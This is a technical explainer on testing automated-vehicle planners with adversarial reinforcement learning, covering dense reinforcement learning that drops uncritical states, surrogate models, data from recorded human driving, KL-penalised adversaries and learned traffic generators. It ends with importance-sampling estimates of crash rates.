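Rare collisions can stall learning even when the search space is small. Suppose one background vehicle chooses once among 33 manoeuvres, and the test vehicle crashes only if the background vehicle picks the hardest braking. The untrained policy picks that manoeuvre one time in a million. A tester who tried each manoeuvre once would find the crash within 33 runs, but a learner that samples from its own policy has only a 1% chance of seeing a crash in 10,000 runs.

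Eight background vehicles have 10¹⁶¹⁶ possible sequences, too many to list. But if the test vehicle brakes so late that it crashes in three runs out of ten, 10,000 runs contain about 3,000 crashes. The learner can compare these with the other 7,000 runs to find which manoeuvres make a crash more likely.

Testing a good planner in heavy traffic means searching a high-dimensional space for rare collisions. Liu and Feng point out that rarity and high dimensionality each block the usual remedy for the other. Deep learning can handle high-dimensional spaces, but only if enough of the samples are informative. Importance sampling handles rarity by making dangerous events more common and then reweighting the results to correct for this, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

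The 2022 preprint on the curse of rarity describes rarity as completely different from dimensionality, whereas the version published in 2024 describes the curse as a compound of the two. The older usage is clearer and fits the theorem better, because the number of variables in the scenario doesn't appear in the theorem.

### What rarity does to the policy gradient

In the earlier cut-in example, the background vehicle cut in with probability 0.2, a quarter of the cut-ins ended in a crash, and the gradient, which is an average over runs, came to 0.04. The 5% of runs that end in a crash each contribute 0.8, and the others contribute nothing.

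That average is the signal. The noise is the typical size of one run's contribution, measured as the root mean square, which is √(0.05 × 0.64) = 0.18. The signal-to-noise ratio of one run is therefore 0.22, the square root of the crash probability. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), a paper on training language models, proves that if the reward is zero except when some event happens, the ratio can't exceed the square root of that event's probability, so 0.22 is the best case here.

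Averaging over n runs multiplies the ratio by √n. To make the signal five times as large as the noise, the learner needs at least 25 runs divided by the crash probability:

| Situation | Crash probability per run | Best signal-to-noise ratio of one run | Runs needed for a ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy cuts in 20% of the time | 0.05 | 0.22 | 500 |
| Policy cuts in as often as human drivers (1 in 10,000) | 0.000025 | 0.005 | 1 million |
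| Feng and colleagues' test vehicle in ordinary traffic | 0.000000158 | 0.0004 | 158 million |

These are the runs for one reliable update, and training takes many updates.

The last row is a worst case for an adversary, because its learning depends on the crash probability under its own policy. An untrained network that picks manoeuvres nearly at random drives much more dangerously than people do, as Doreste and colleagues' test with random driving showed.

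Experiments outside driving suggest that learning stalls even when successes are far more common than one in a million. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) compared several methods, including proximal policy optimisation, which made progress only when at least about one in 100 attempts succeeded. At one in 1,000, only the paper's new method made meaningful progress. It gives special treatment to attempts that are both surprising and successful, so that the rest don't drown them out.

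### Runs that cancel out on average

In the example, a run without a crash adds nothing, so it wastes computing time but does no other harm. Practical methods are noisier. They usually subtract the value network's estimate of the state's value from the reward, so that the learner reinforces a manoeuvre only if it turned out better than expected. This reduces noise when the estimate is good, but at the start of training the network's outputs are arbitrary.

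Suppose the network gives a value of 0.5 to a harmless state, one in which no manoeuvre can lead to a crash, and the vehicle cuts in a fifth of the time. Every run from that state ends with a reward of 0, which is 0.5 worse than expected. A run in which the vehicle cuts in contributes −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4 to the gradient, and a run in which it stays in its lane contributes −0.5 × −0.2 = 0.1. These contributions average out to zero over many runs, but a single batch rarely contains the two kinds of run in exactly a one-to-four ratio, so a random remainder is left. With thousands of harmless states and only a few informative ones, these remainders can outweigh the signal from the informative ones.

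Liu and Feng state this as a theorem about any network trained by gradient steps. Let Y be one sample's contribution to the gradient. Divide the samples into a normal set A, whose contributions average to zero, and a rare critical set B. The ordinary estimator averages all the Ys. The alternative counts only those from B:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i \,\mathbb{I}_B(X_i)$$

where the indicator 𝕀 is 1 if sample i belongs to B and 0 otherwise. The theorem has three parts:

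1. Both estimators have the same average, the true gradient μ. Dropping A changes nothing on average because its contributions sum to zero.
2. The estimator that uses only B never has the higher variance. The saving per sample is the average of Y² over the normal samples, counting the critical ones as zero, and a square can't be negative.
3. If the size of Y² doesn't depend on whether a sample is critical, the variance falls at least in proportion to the share of critical samples, ρ. With ρ = 0.001, it falls at least a thousandfold.

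Suppose one sample in 1,000 is critical. A critical sample contributes +2 three times out of four and −2 otherwise, for an average of 1. A normal sample contributes +2 or −2 with equal probability, so the true gradient is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. The variance of one sample is about 4 if the learner uses every sample, and about 0.004 if it uses only critical samples and counts the rest as zero. The noise in the averaged estimate shrinks to the size of the true gradient after 4 million samples with the first method and after 4,000 with the second.

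Only about four of those 4,000 samples are critical, since n still counts every sample. Finding them requires simulating all 4,000, so the method reduces noise, but each run takes as much work to simulate as before.

Liu and Feng define rarity as a logarithm, r = −log₁₀ ρ, so they say the ordinary estimator's variance grows exponentially with rarity. It grows only in inverse proportion to the probability ρ itself, so if critical samples become ten times as rare, the variance ratio becomes ten times as large.

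### Dense reinforcement learning

The theorem is useful only if a program can tell which samples are normal. Feng and colleagues sort individual moments of driving rather than whole runs. They call a state *uncritical* if every available manoeuvre leads to the same expected reward, and *critical* otherwise. They call the resulting training method dense reinforcement learning (D2RL).

Uncritical states add nothing to the true gradient, for a reason that takes one line of algebra. Let q(s,a) be the expected reward after taking manoeuvre a in state s, and v(s) the expected reward of the state overall. If q(s,a) equals v(s) for every a, the state's contribution is

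$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, q(s,a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = v(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s) = v(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The first step works because π ∇log π equals ∇π. The last step works because the probabilities of the manoeuvres always add up to 1, so raising some must lower others by the same total amount.

For instance, suppose the crash probability is 0.3 whether or not the background vehicle cuts in, and the policy cuts in with probability 0.2. Cutting in then adds 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.048 to the average update, and staying in lane adds 0.8 × 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.048. These cancel, but each run that ends in a crash still gives an update of 0.8 or −0.2, and these updates are all noise.

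An uncritical state can be safe, as when the only other car on the road is 100 m away, or it can be one where two cars are half a second from an impact that nobody can prevent.

Training goes like this:

1. The simulator runs the traffic as usual, and at every step a separate program estimates how critical the state is.
2. If the state is uncritical, the simulator moves on without passing the observation or reward to the learner.
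3. The training program treats each critical state as if the next critical state followed it directly, however much time passed in between. The reward at the end of the run goes to the last critical state in the chain.
4. If a run contains no critical states, the training program drops the whole run.
5. An ordinary learning method, here proximal policy optimisation, updates the policy and the value network from the shortened chains.

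Feng and colleagues could use this method with an existing software library because it changes only the data given to the learner. The effect is like training in an environment with no uneventful periods.

Shortening the chain also changes how credit for a crash reaches earlier manoeuvres. Proximal policy optimisation judges a manoeuvre by a sum of surprises:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

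Each δ compares the value of a state with the reward received there plus the value of the next state. V is the value network's estimate, γ is the discount factor, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later δs get.

In the crash described earlier, a lane change followed a cut-in by 2.8 seconds, with 28 uncritical steps between them. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, for example, a surprise at the lane change counts towards the cut-in with a weight of 0.95²⁹, or about 0.23. The 28 surprises in between get larger weights, although early in training they are only differences between arbitrary numbers. Removing the uncritical steps puts the lane change directly after the cut-in, so its surprise has a weight of 0.95 and no noise comes between them.

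### The eight-vehicle failure search

Feng and colleagues tested the method in the eight-vehicle failure search described earlier, in which only a crash earns points. The network controls only vehicles within 120 m of the test vehicle and can set their acceleration from −4 to 2 m/s² in steps of 0.2.

The network was trained twice with proximal policy optimisation, once on all the data and once on critical states only. The discount factor was 1, so a crash late in a run counted as much as an early one. Training ran on 500 processor cores, and each update used 60,000 time steps of data.

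The filter removed 99.3% of the steps and 80.5% of the complete runs. At 133 steps per run, that leaves an average of about one critical step per run, or about five for each run it kept.

Only the dense learner made crashes more frequent. In one crash it caused, the test vehicle swerved to avoid a car cutting in and hit another car beside it. Feng and colleagues used the same method to train an environment for measuring crash rates, which is a harder learning problem.

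The comparison is strong evidence that something about the discarded data prevented learning, because the network, the reward and the learning method were the same both times. It is weaker evidence of how much the filter helps in general, because Feng and colleagues compared it only with the simplest alternative, a learner that gets no reward until its first crash. Shaped rewards and hindsight experience replay also help with sparse rewards, and either might have enabled the ordinary learner to learn.

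It is also unclear how much driving was simulated for each learner. The simulator returns only critical steps to the dense learner. If the 60,000 steps per update count only those, each dense update drew on about 8.6 million simulated steps, 143 times as many as an ordinary one. Part of the advantage would then come from extra simulation. Many testers would accept the extra simulation, since simulating traffic takes little compute and updating a network on useless data wastes some, but this gain is different from the one in the theorem.

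No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment.

### How much noise the filter removes

Dense learning removed 99.3% of the steps, and Feng and colleagues conclude from this that it cut the variance of the gradient estimate by about 99.3%. This conclusion relies on the third part of the theorem, which assumes that the squared contributions of critical and uncritical states are equally large. They defend the assumption only for early training, when the policy and the value estimates are random and every state's contributions look similar.

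The assumption is likely to fail later on. As the value network learns that nothing happens in most states, its surprises there shrink, while crashes keep producing large ones in the critical states. The share of variance that the filter removes depends on how much larger the critical contributions are:

| Average squared contribution of a critical step, relative to an uncritical one | Variance removed by dropping 99.3% of steps |
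|---|---|
| The same | 99.3% |
| 10 times as large | 93% |
| 100 times as large | 59% |
| 1,000 times as large | 12% |

When the learner uses raw rewards and no value estimate, as in the first cut-in example, the uncritical steps of a crash-free run contribute zero, so dropping them removes no variance.

So 99.3% is best read as an estimate for the start of training, which is still when it matters most because the ordinary learner got stuck there. The other two parts of the theorem don't need the assumption. The filter leaves the average gradient unchanged and doesn't add variance as long as it discards only uncritical states.

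### Recognising critical states in advance

To apply the definition exactly, the tester would need to know the expected reward of every manoeuvre in every state, and would then have nothing left to learn. Feng and colleagues therefore use a stand-in, the *criticality* of a state. To calculate it, they multiply the probability that a human driver would make each manoeuvre by the probability that the manoeuvre leads to a crash, then add up the results. The crash probability comes from a model that covers only a short time ahead, for example one second. Feng and colleagues say other safety measures would also work, as long as those measures identify every critical state.

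A one-second horizon can miss the run-up to a crash. In an earlier example, a background vehicle 40 m ahead had a 0.02 chance of eventually causing a crash, and dropping back to 12 m raised it to 0.10. The choice at 40 m matters, so the state is critical by the exact definition. But if the two cars are travelling at similar speeds, nothing the background vehicle does at 40 m can cause a crash within a second, so the filter would discard the state and the learner would get no credit for dropping back. The learner can connect two dangerous moments 2.8 seconds apart, but it can't learn a gradual approach in which every moment looks harmless.

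The crash probabilities may also be wrong, because the tester can't see inside the driving system and has to estimate them with a *surrogate model*, a known driving rule that stands in for the system. Suppose the real planner swerves into the next lane whenever a car 50 m ahead brakes gently, but the surrogate only slows down. The filter then marks these states as uncritical, so the learner never trains on them and misses the flaw.

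Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, make this requirement explicit. They use a simple form of dense reinforcement learning that keeps a table of crash probabilities instead of training a network. Every entry starts at zero, and the program updates only the entries for states that the surrogates mark as critical. They prove that the table converges to the right values if the program keeps revisiting all the critical states and the surrogates mark every state from which the test vehicle can crash. If the surrogates miss such a state, its entry stays at zero forever, however long the training lasts. (They count a state as critical if a crash is possible from it at all, so two cars about to collide are in a critical state here, although they aren't under Feng and colleagues' definition.)

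A poor surrogate can make a testing environment miss crashes. In one simulation, the test vehicle and a background vehicle both overtook a slower car. When the testing environment was built from one overly cautious surrogate, the estimated crash rate of a less cautious test vehicle never reached the true figure. The surrogate avoided crashes that the test vehicle would have had, so the environment rarely tested those situations. An equal mix of three surrogates with normal, aggressive and conservative styles gave the right rate for all three test vehicles. The experiment estimated crash rates, and the environment with the bad surrogate didn't use dense learning, but a failure search that relies on the same kind of filter would also miss crashes that its surrogate avoids.

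In that study, the dense learner had to find the mix of surrogates that best resembled the vehicle under test. One test vehicle was an exact copy of the first surrogate, so the correct weights were 1, 0 and 0. After about 38,000 tests, the learned weights were 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. This suggests that the method learns correctly when the surrogates cover the vehicle's failures, but Feng co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check.

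Other researchers find the important moments without a model of the test vehicle. One method in *Mining the Long Tail* (2025), a paper on training a driving system from recorded human driving, looks for unusual manoeuvres. It counts how often each combination of acceleration and turning rate occurs across millions of recorded moments, and gives high scores to rare ones such as emergency braking. It can score single moments or whole scenarios, and a scenario's score is the 95th percentile of its moments' scores. Scoring whole scenarios keeps the run-up that a filter on single moments might discard. The method can miss dangerous moments in which the driver does something ordinary. If a car could have cut in with deadly results but stayed in its lane, the manoeuvre looks routine, even though the choice mattered a great deal.

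### Why near misses have to stay in

A learner trained only on runs that end in a crash cannot tell which manoeuvres are more dangerous. Suppose again that cutting in causes a crash a quarter of the time and braking in front a fifth of the time. In the runs that ended in a crash, both manoeuvres have a crash rate of 100%. To compare them, the learner must also count the times each one caused no crash. Dense reinforcement learning therefore keeps the critical states of crash-free runs as well.

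Liu and Feng make the same argument about training the driving system itself. A crash provides the penalty, but only a near miss shows what the vehicle should have done. They add that a run that ends in a crash may include long stretches before anyone does anything dangerous, and that these belong with the normal data.

Later work from the same group supports this. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), near misses are about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated testing, and training on both improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% in tests at Mcity, the university's test track. Henry Liu, who co-wrote the papers on the curse of rarity, compares the problem to a seesaw, because after engineers train the system to fix one failure, another side of the same failure or a completely new one later appears. It isn't clear how much of the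 gain came from the near misses, because the university's summary doesn't specify whether the 90% is relative to training on crashes alone.

*Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) alternates between training the background vehicles and training the driving system. It steers the background vehicles towards near misses, using a score for how severe each one is, on the reasoning that a driving system learns most from an opponent slightly better than itself. An adversary that wins every time would again create scenarios the driving system cannot solve.

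Removing the uncritical data is also riskier when the learner is the driving system, because whether a state is critical depends on the reward. An adversary rewarded only for crashes has nothing to gain at most moments on a highway, but a driving system that is also rewarded for making good progress has something to gain at almost all of them, since accelerating on an empty road earns more reward than braking. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* therefore trains the driving system on ordinary and adversarial experience together, storing each in its own memory. This keeps the rare attacks from getting lost among the ordinary driving, and the system still learns to drive efficiently when it isn't under attack.

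## Driving data as a limit on the search

Dense reinforcement learning leaves out uninformative moments, but it gives the adversary no information about how people drive, which recordings of real traffic can supply.

The main argument for using driving data is that it shrinks the search space. In a simulator, a learner may use every manoeuvre that physics allows, but no driver would produce most sequences of these manoeuvres. Suppose that at any moment a human driver might plausibly make a third of the 33 manoeuvres. Eight background vehicles that choose once a second make 104 choices over 400 m, so a random sequence looks human throughout less than once in 10⁴⁹ tries. *(Re)2H2O* (Niu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) argues that without recorded driving as a constraint, the problem of high dimensionality "will be magnified". That wording is slightly off, because removing the data gives the learner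 more options at each choice but leaves the number of choices at 104.

### Three uses of recorded driving

The strictest use of driving data is to forbid any manoeuvre that no recorded driver made in a similar situation, as Sun and colleagues did in the bounded version of their highway adversary. If that leaves 11 of the 33 manoeuvres at each step, the learner still has 104 choices to make, but the number of possible sequences drops from 10¹⁵⁸ to 10¹⁰⁸.

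A milder use of driving data is to penalise manoeuvres that people rarely make. Every sequence remains possible, so the search space keeps the same number of variables and the same volume, but the learner spends less time in the unlikely parts.

The tester can also train a network on real traffic and search only among the movements it generates. Only this approach can reduce the number of variables, and whether it does depends on how the search controls the network. Mei and colleagues' network proposes 32 whole paths for a vehicle, so with eight vehicles the search would have eight choices to make instead of 104, and about a trillion combinations. *SaFeR* (2026) instead builds the adversary's path from many small movements, choosing each from those that a traffic model rates as probable, so it still has a choice to make at every step.

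The number of variables matters most for older search methods. Common black-box methods, which use only the score of each run, work with up to about 20 variables, according to *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Making the traffic realistic does not by itself bring the number down to that level. In *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022), vehicles drive according to recorded frequencies, yet one 20-second overtaking scenario has more than 1,400 variables, because each of its 201 time steps has five state variables and two action variables. The states largely follow from the actions, but the actions alone account for 402 variables.

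### Building traffic from recordings

A tester needs to know how often human drivers make each manoeuvre to forbid or penalise the unlikely ones. Feng, Yan and colleagues store these frequencies in tables in their naturalistic driving environment, the basis of their highway tests.

The recordings came from two University of Michigan programmes that fitted ordinary cars with cameras and data recorders. In one, 108 drivers shared sixteen Honda Accords for over 40 days. The equipment logged the vehicles' positions, speeds, accelerations and distances from the lane markings ten times a second. Feng, Yan and colleagues kept only highway driving at 20 to 40 m/s on dry roads in daylight, leaving about 186 million data points, including about 14,000 lane changes.

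They turned the data into traffic as follows:

1. They sorted the data into six situations: free driving, following another car, cutting in, and changing lane with zero, one or two vehicles alongside.
2. They described each moment by a few numbers. For car following, these are the gap and the two cars' speeds.
3. For each such state, they counted how often drivers made each of the 33 manoeuvres, and used the shares as probabilities.
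4. To start a simulation, the program places one vehicle in each lane at a speed drawn from the recordings, then adds the others one by one at recorded gaps and relative speeds.
5. Every second, the program draws a manoeuvre for each vehicle from the tables, and the simulator moves the vehicles.

Counting works only because of assumptions about what drivers ignore. The probability of a whole scenario x becomes a product of small factors:

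$$P(x) = P(s(0)) \prod_k \prod_i P\big(u_i(k) \mid s_{N_i}(k)\big)$$

Here u_i(k) is the manoeuvre of vehicle i at step k, and N_i is the set of vehicles that influence it. The product over k assumes that drivers respond only to the current state. The product over i assumes that drivers choose simultaneously and independently. Using only the vehicles in N_i assumes, for example, that a driver following another car responds to that car alone.

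These assumptions greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Treating eight vehicles as independent cuts the number of probabilities needed for each state from 1.4 trillion, one for each joint manoeuvre, to 33 per vehicle. At ten levels per number, car following has 1,000 states, compared with 10³⁶ for the whole scene. With 31 possible accelerations, the car-following table has 31,000 entries, which 186 million data points can fill, though unevenly. The assumptions don't shrink the search, however, because an adversary in this traffic still has 104 choices to make.

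Lane changes are harder to cover. With one vehicle alongside, the state consists of two gaps and three speeds, which gives 100,000 combinations at ten levels each. Even if all 14,000 lane changes came from this situation, at least 86,000 combinations would have no examples.

The assumptions also make the simulated traffic less realistic. When two real drivers head for the same gap, one of them normally notices and holds back. The simulated drivers choose independently, so both may go. They can't change speed while changing lane either, because Feng, Yan and colleagues set the acceleration to zero during the manoeuvre.

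In a check of the result, about 20,000 km of simulated traffic closely matched the recorded speeds and gaps. This is good evidence about ordinary driving, but it shows little about the seconds before a crash, because they hardly affect average speeds and gaps.

Traffic models with hand-written rules can miss crashes that occur in traffic built from data. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) reports testing one vehicle on 5 million drives of 400 m in each kind of traffic. The vehicle crashed 276 times in the traffic built from data. It never crashed in SUMO's traffic, because SUMO's standard drivers follow rules designed to prevent accidents.

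### Penalising unlikely manoeuvres

The usual penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The learner maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p), \qquad D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}$$

where π is the adversarial policy, p is the human one, r is the reward and λ sets the size of the penalty. For a single decision, the best policy is the human one with each manoeuvre reweighted by its reward:

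$$\pi(a) \propto p(a)\, e^{r(a)/\lambda}$$

In the earlier cut-in example, p is one in 10,000 and r, the probability of a crash, is a quarter. With λ = 0.1, the adversary cuts in about 12 times in 10,000. With λ = 0.02, it cuts in 96% of the time. Reducing λ to a fifth of its value can therefore turn nearly normal traffic into almost constant attacks. But a manoeuvre with p = 0 stays at zero for any λ, so if the human frequencies come straight from counts, the adversary can never use a manoeuvre that is missing from the recorded data.

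Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, replace the counts with a network that imitates human drivers. They train it by *generative adversarial imitation learning*, in which a second network learns to classify driving as recorded or generated, and the imitator gets a higher reward when its driving is classified as recorded. They then train the adversary with proximal policy optimisation and a reward, based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, for driving naturally.

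Hao and colleagues report a 44% efficiency gain on NGSIM, a set of recorded American highway traffic. Efficiency here is a weighted score that combines naturalness and adversariality, so the gain doesn't mean that the search needed 44% less simulation. On a second dataset, INTERACTION, the gain was 1%. The collision rate fell from 62.84% to 42.17%, while accelerations and steering became less extreme. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes the same trade-off across the field, where optimising only for danger can make the driving unrealistic and strict realism can weaken the attack. The lost collisions, about a third of the total, may have had no value for testing, or some may have revealed real flaws in the system under test.

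Liu, Zhang and colleagues apply a learned plausibility score to whole scenarios. Their learner edits a recorded scene instead of driving a vehicle. At each step it adds a vehicle, alters or replaces a vehicle's path, or blocks part of the road. To score plausibility, they train a network on recorded traffic to compress a path into a short code and rebuild it. The network rebuilds ordinary paths accurately and odd ones badly, so a large error lowers the learner's reward. When the editing stops, the learner gets a larger reward the fewer safe plans remain for the test vehicle, but a penalty if none remain.

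The edited scenes made the test vehicle crash in 7.8% of cases. STRIVE, an earlier method that searches over the compressed code of a scene, reached 4.3%, and black-box search without a learned traffic model reached 1.1% and 3.7%. Liu, Zhang and colleagues say their scenes were also more plausible on every measure, but STRIVE's accelerations were marginally closer to the recorded ones. A version of their method that could only alter existing paths caused crashes in 3.2% of cases, and letting it add vehicles raised this to 5.6%, so part of the gain came from the larger search space. They didn't test the method without the plausibility score, so the results don't show how much the driving data helped.

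Niu and colleagues did compare training with and without data, on recordings from German motorways. But they use the data in the opposite way from a naturalness penalty. Their learner trains on a mix of recorded and simulated driving, and the training lowers its value estimates for the recorded manoeuvres and raises them for the simulated ones. This pushes the learner away from ordinary driving, which they consider too cautious to reveal failures. The table shows the results against a test vehicle that used a standard car-following model:

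| Background vehicles | Collision rate, recorded and simulated data | Collision rate, simulated only | Collision rate, recorded only | Collisions per second, recorded and simulated data | Collisions per second, simulated only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 79.1% | 27.6% | 1.09 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 42.0% | 57.2% | 4.6% | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 38.5% | 35.5% | 8.0% | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 25.1% | 21.3% | 4.9% | 0.49 | 0.11 |

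The learner without recordings caused more collisions than the one with them when there were one or two background vehicles, but fewer when there were three or four. The same reversal at three vehicles appeared with two other test vehicles. The learner without recordings had a lower collision rate per second of testing, by a factor of 1.8 with one background vehicle and 4.5 with four. These results are the most direct evidence that data matter more as traffic gets busier, although they come from only three training runs per setting.

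The recordings may have helped by giving the learner examples of several cars moving sensibly together. The version without them also lacked the reversed penalty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the recordings from that of the penalty. The result isn't evidence that human-like driving is easier to search, because the method directs the search away from human-like driving.

### Searching inside a traffic model

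A scenario combines discrete choices, such as the road layout and which cars interact, with continuous ones, such as speeds and timing, and the combination has to obey physics and make sense as traffic. *SPHINX* (2026) gives this as the reason many recent methods search through a learned generator.

*Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the crash and works backwards. The program takes a recorded scene and picks a moment, an angle and a speed difference for the collision, which determine where the other car must be on impact. A traffic model then predicts that car's motion in reverse, half a second at a time, until the start of the scene. The model learned to predict both forwards and backwards in time from ordinary traffic, without any crash data. The program discards paths that turn too sharply or in which the car mostly waits for the test vehicle to arrive. The search covers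 only the moment, angle and speed difference, and the traffic model generates the other car's path.

On 500 scenes from Waymo's recorded traffic, this produced a collision every time, compared with 47% to 58% for three earlier methods. The design almost guarantees this result, because the test vehicle keeps to its recorded path while the model constructs the attack. A vehicle that could react might brake and avoid the crash. The adversary also hit other traffic in 39% of cases, against 26% to 36% for the earlier methods, which does not suggest realistic driving, although its speeds and accelerations matched the recordings nearly as well as those of the best earlier method.

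Liu, Peng and colleagues also trained driving systems on the generated scenes. These systems crashed in 11% of 100 ordinary test scenes, compared with 14% for systems trained only on recorded traffic. In 100 generated collision scenes, the rates were 25% and 30%.

ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), updates the generator during the search. The generator, a model trained on recorded traffic, proposes several paths for the adversary. ADV-0 overlays each path on the test vehicle's recent drives and estimates how much reward the vehicle would lose, without running the simulator. It then adjusts the model to make the more damaging path in each pair more probable, while a Kullback–Leibler penalty keeps the model close to its original version. The ideal result follows the reweighting formula given earlier, applied to whole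 paths instead of single manoeuvres. The estimate ranked the two paths in a pair in the same order as full simulation 80% of the time.

Against a rule-based driver on Waymo scenes, ADV-0 caused collisions in 45.8% of cases, compared with 43.1% for the best competing method with a learned traffic model and 19.0% for unaltered recorded traffic. Against a driver trained by reinforcement learning, the figures were 40.7%, 37.6% and 16.8%. ADV-0's gain over the best competing learned method was about three percentage points in both tests. A simple heuristic attack caused far more collisions, in 74.7% and 69.6% of cases respectively, presumably because it was not constrained to stay close to recorded traffic.

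Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, leave the traffic model unchanged and steer it while it generates. A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from corrupted examples, so it can start from pure noise and clean it up step by step into a realistic path. At each step, the program nudges the adversary's path towards a goal such as entering the test vehicle's lane or braking in front of it. The target distribution again has the same form:

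$$p(x) \propto q(x)\, e^{-\beta E(x)}$$

Here q is the traffic model's own distribution, E is low when the path meets the goal, and β sets how strongly the program steers the path toward the goal. The diffusion model still generates a position and heading for every vehicle at every step, so the search has as many variables as before.

Pal and colleagues trained the model on nuPlan, a dataset with 1,500 hours of human driving, and tested two planners on 25 scenes in which one car cut in and braked. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 4% to 23% for one planner and 26% for the other, or from one collision in the 25 scenes to about six. The planner that did better in normal traffic did worse under attack, and neither steered around the danger in these scenes. The adversary's driving differed from normal about as much as that of an earlier diffusion method. Pal and colleagues chose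 the scenes by hand, using criteria fixed in advance, and acknowledge that this may have introduced some bias.

### Whether the crashes that matter lie inside the data

The argument that data make the search easier without losing anything important has four steps:

1. A search without data spends most of its effort on traffic that no driver would produce.
2. Recorded driving takes up a far smaller part of the space.
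3. The crashes that matter lie in that part.
4. A learner can find them there.

Niu and colleagues' results suggest that the wasted effort matters mainly with three or more background vehicles, because with fewer, the learner without driving data caused more collisions. Recorded driving almost certainly covers only a small part of the search space, but the generators trained on it still found collisions.

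The claim that the crashes that matter lie inside the recorded range is weak, because data are thinnest near crashes. If each of Feng, Yan and colleagues' 186 million data points is one reading, the recordings cover about 5,200 hours, or roughly 350,000 miles at 30 m/s. According to the same paper, human drivers in the US average 479,000 miles between highway accidents, so the data might not contain any.

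Rare manoeuvres can be missing from the data too. If drivers cut in at one of every 10,000 opportunities and the data hold 1,000 moments like the one being simulated, there is about a 90% chance that no recorded driver cut in. Feng, Yan and colleagues treat a manoeuvre with zero frequency as impossible, so the adversary could never try it. The hardest braking they allow is 4 m/s², which excludes emergency stops. Their recordings also leave out rain, darkness and slow traffic, so tests built on them can't find flaws that appear only in those conditions.

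The best reply is that driving data can contain the parts of a crash without containing the crash itself. For example, simulated traffic can draw a cut-in and braking soon after a lane change separately, then combine them into a sequence that nobody recorded. Adv-BMT relies on a similar idea when it builds the approach to a crash from ordinary movements. The reply fails when the data lacks one of the parts, as it lacks an emergency stop here.

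Another reply is to add data about crashes. *RCG* (2025) shapes its attacks with a representation of how real crashes unfold, and criticises earlier methods for pursuing collisions so hard that the adversary drives unrealistically. *TeraSim* (2025) uses records of real dangerous events to set how often each kind of dangerous behaviour occurs in the simulation. Liu, Wang and colleagues use studies of crash causes to work out how much each human error contributes to each type of crash, then adjust how often the errors occur to match. They assume that crashes rise in proportion to the errors that cause them. This assumption fails if a crash takes two errors at once, since doubling the frequency of both would quadruple the crashes.

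Measuring crash rates requires some such correction. In the data-built environment with 276 crashes, the test vehicle crashed about once every 4,500 miles. In Feng, Yan and colleagues' environment, a vehicle built from the same two driving models crashed once every 513,000 miles. The vehicles' settings may have differed, but a hundredfold gap suggests that the rate of rare events depends heavily on how the tester turns recordings into traffic.

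For failure search, a wrong frequency does less harm than a wrong zero, and ADV-0 is partly an answer to that problem. As a driving system improves, its remaining failures move into traffic that the original model almost never produces, so the method shifts the model towards them. The paper also proves a lower bound on how well the trained driving system performs in real traffic:

$$J_{\text{real}} \ge J_{\text{adv}} - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D_{KL}}$$

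J is the system's expected total reward in real or adversarial traffic, V_max is the largest possible value, and D_KL is how far the adversary has moved from the original traffic model. The proof assumes that real traffic is close to that model, which is the point in dispute. The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99, a divergence of only 0.0002 subtracts about twice V_max, so the guarantee is not useful.

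ADV-0's test scenes included real recordings selected for danger, such as those with a time-to-collision below 0.4 seconds. When the surrounding traffic could react, driving systems trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of the scenes, compared with 90% for systems trained on unaltered recordings. Adversaries limited by data can therefore prepare a system for real dangers that are rare in ordinary recordings. However, the test scenes come from the same collection of recordings, so they don't cover dangers missing from it.

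A tester can also avoid wrongly ruling out manoeuvres by giving every physically possible one a small minimum probability. With a minimum of one in a million and λ = 0.02, an adversary following the reweighting formula uses an unrecorded manoeuvre about 21% of the time if that manoeuvre causes a crash a quarter of the time. However, the search can then reach the whole volume again, including manoeuvres that no driver would ever make.

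## Estimating crash rates by controlling one vehicle at a time

Recorded driving shows how often each manoeuvre occurs. A tester can use those frequencies to keep a search close to real traffic and to estimate a crash rate from the crashes the search provokes. The estimate relies on *importance sampling*, which samples dangerous events more often than they really occur and weights the results to correct for this.

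### Weighting each crash

Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in naturalistic traffic, q(x) its probability in traffic that the tester steers, and A the event that the test vehicle crashes. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the crash probability unchanged:

$$P(A) = \sum_x P(A \mid x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(A \mid x_i)\, W(x_i), \qquad W(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

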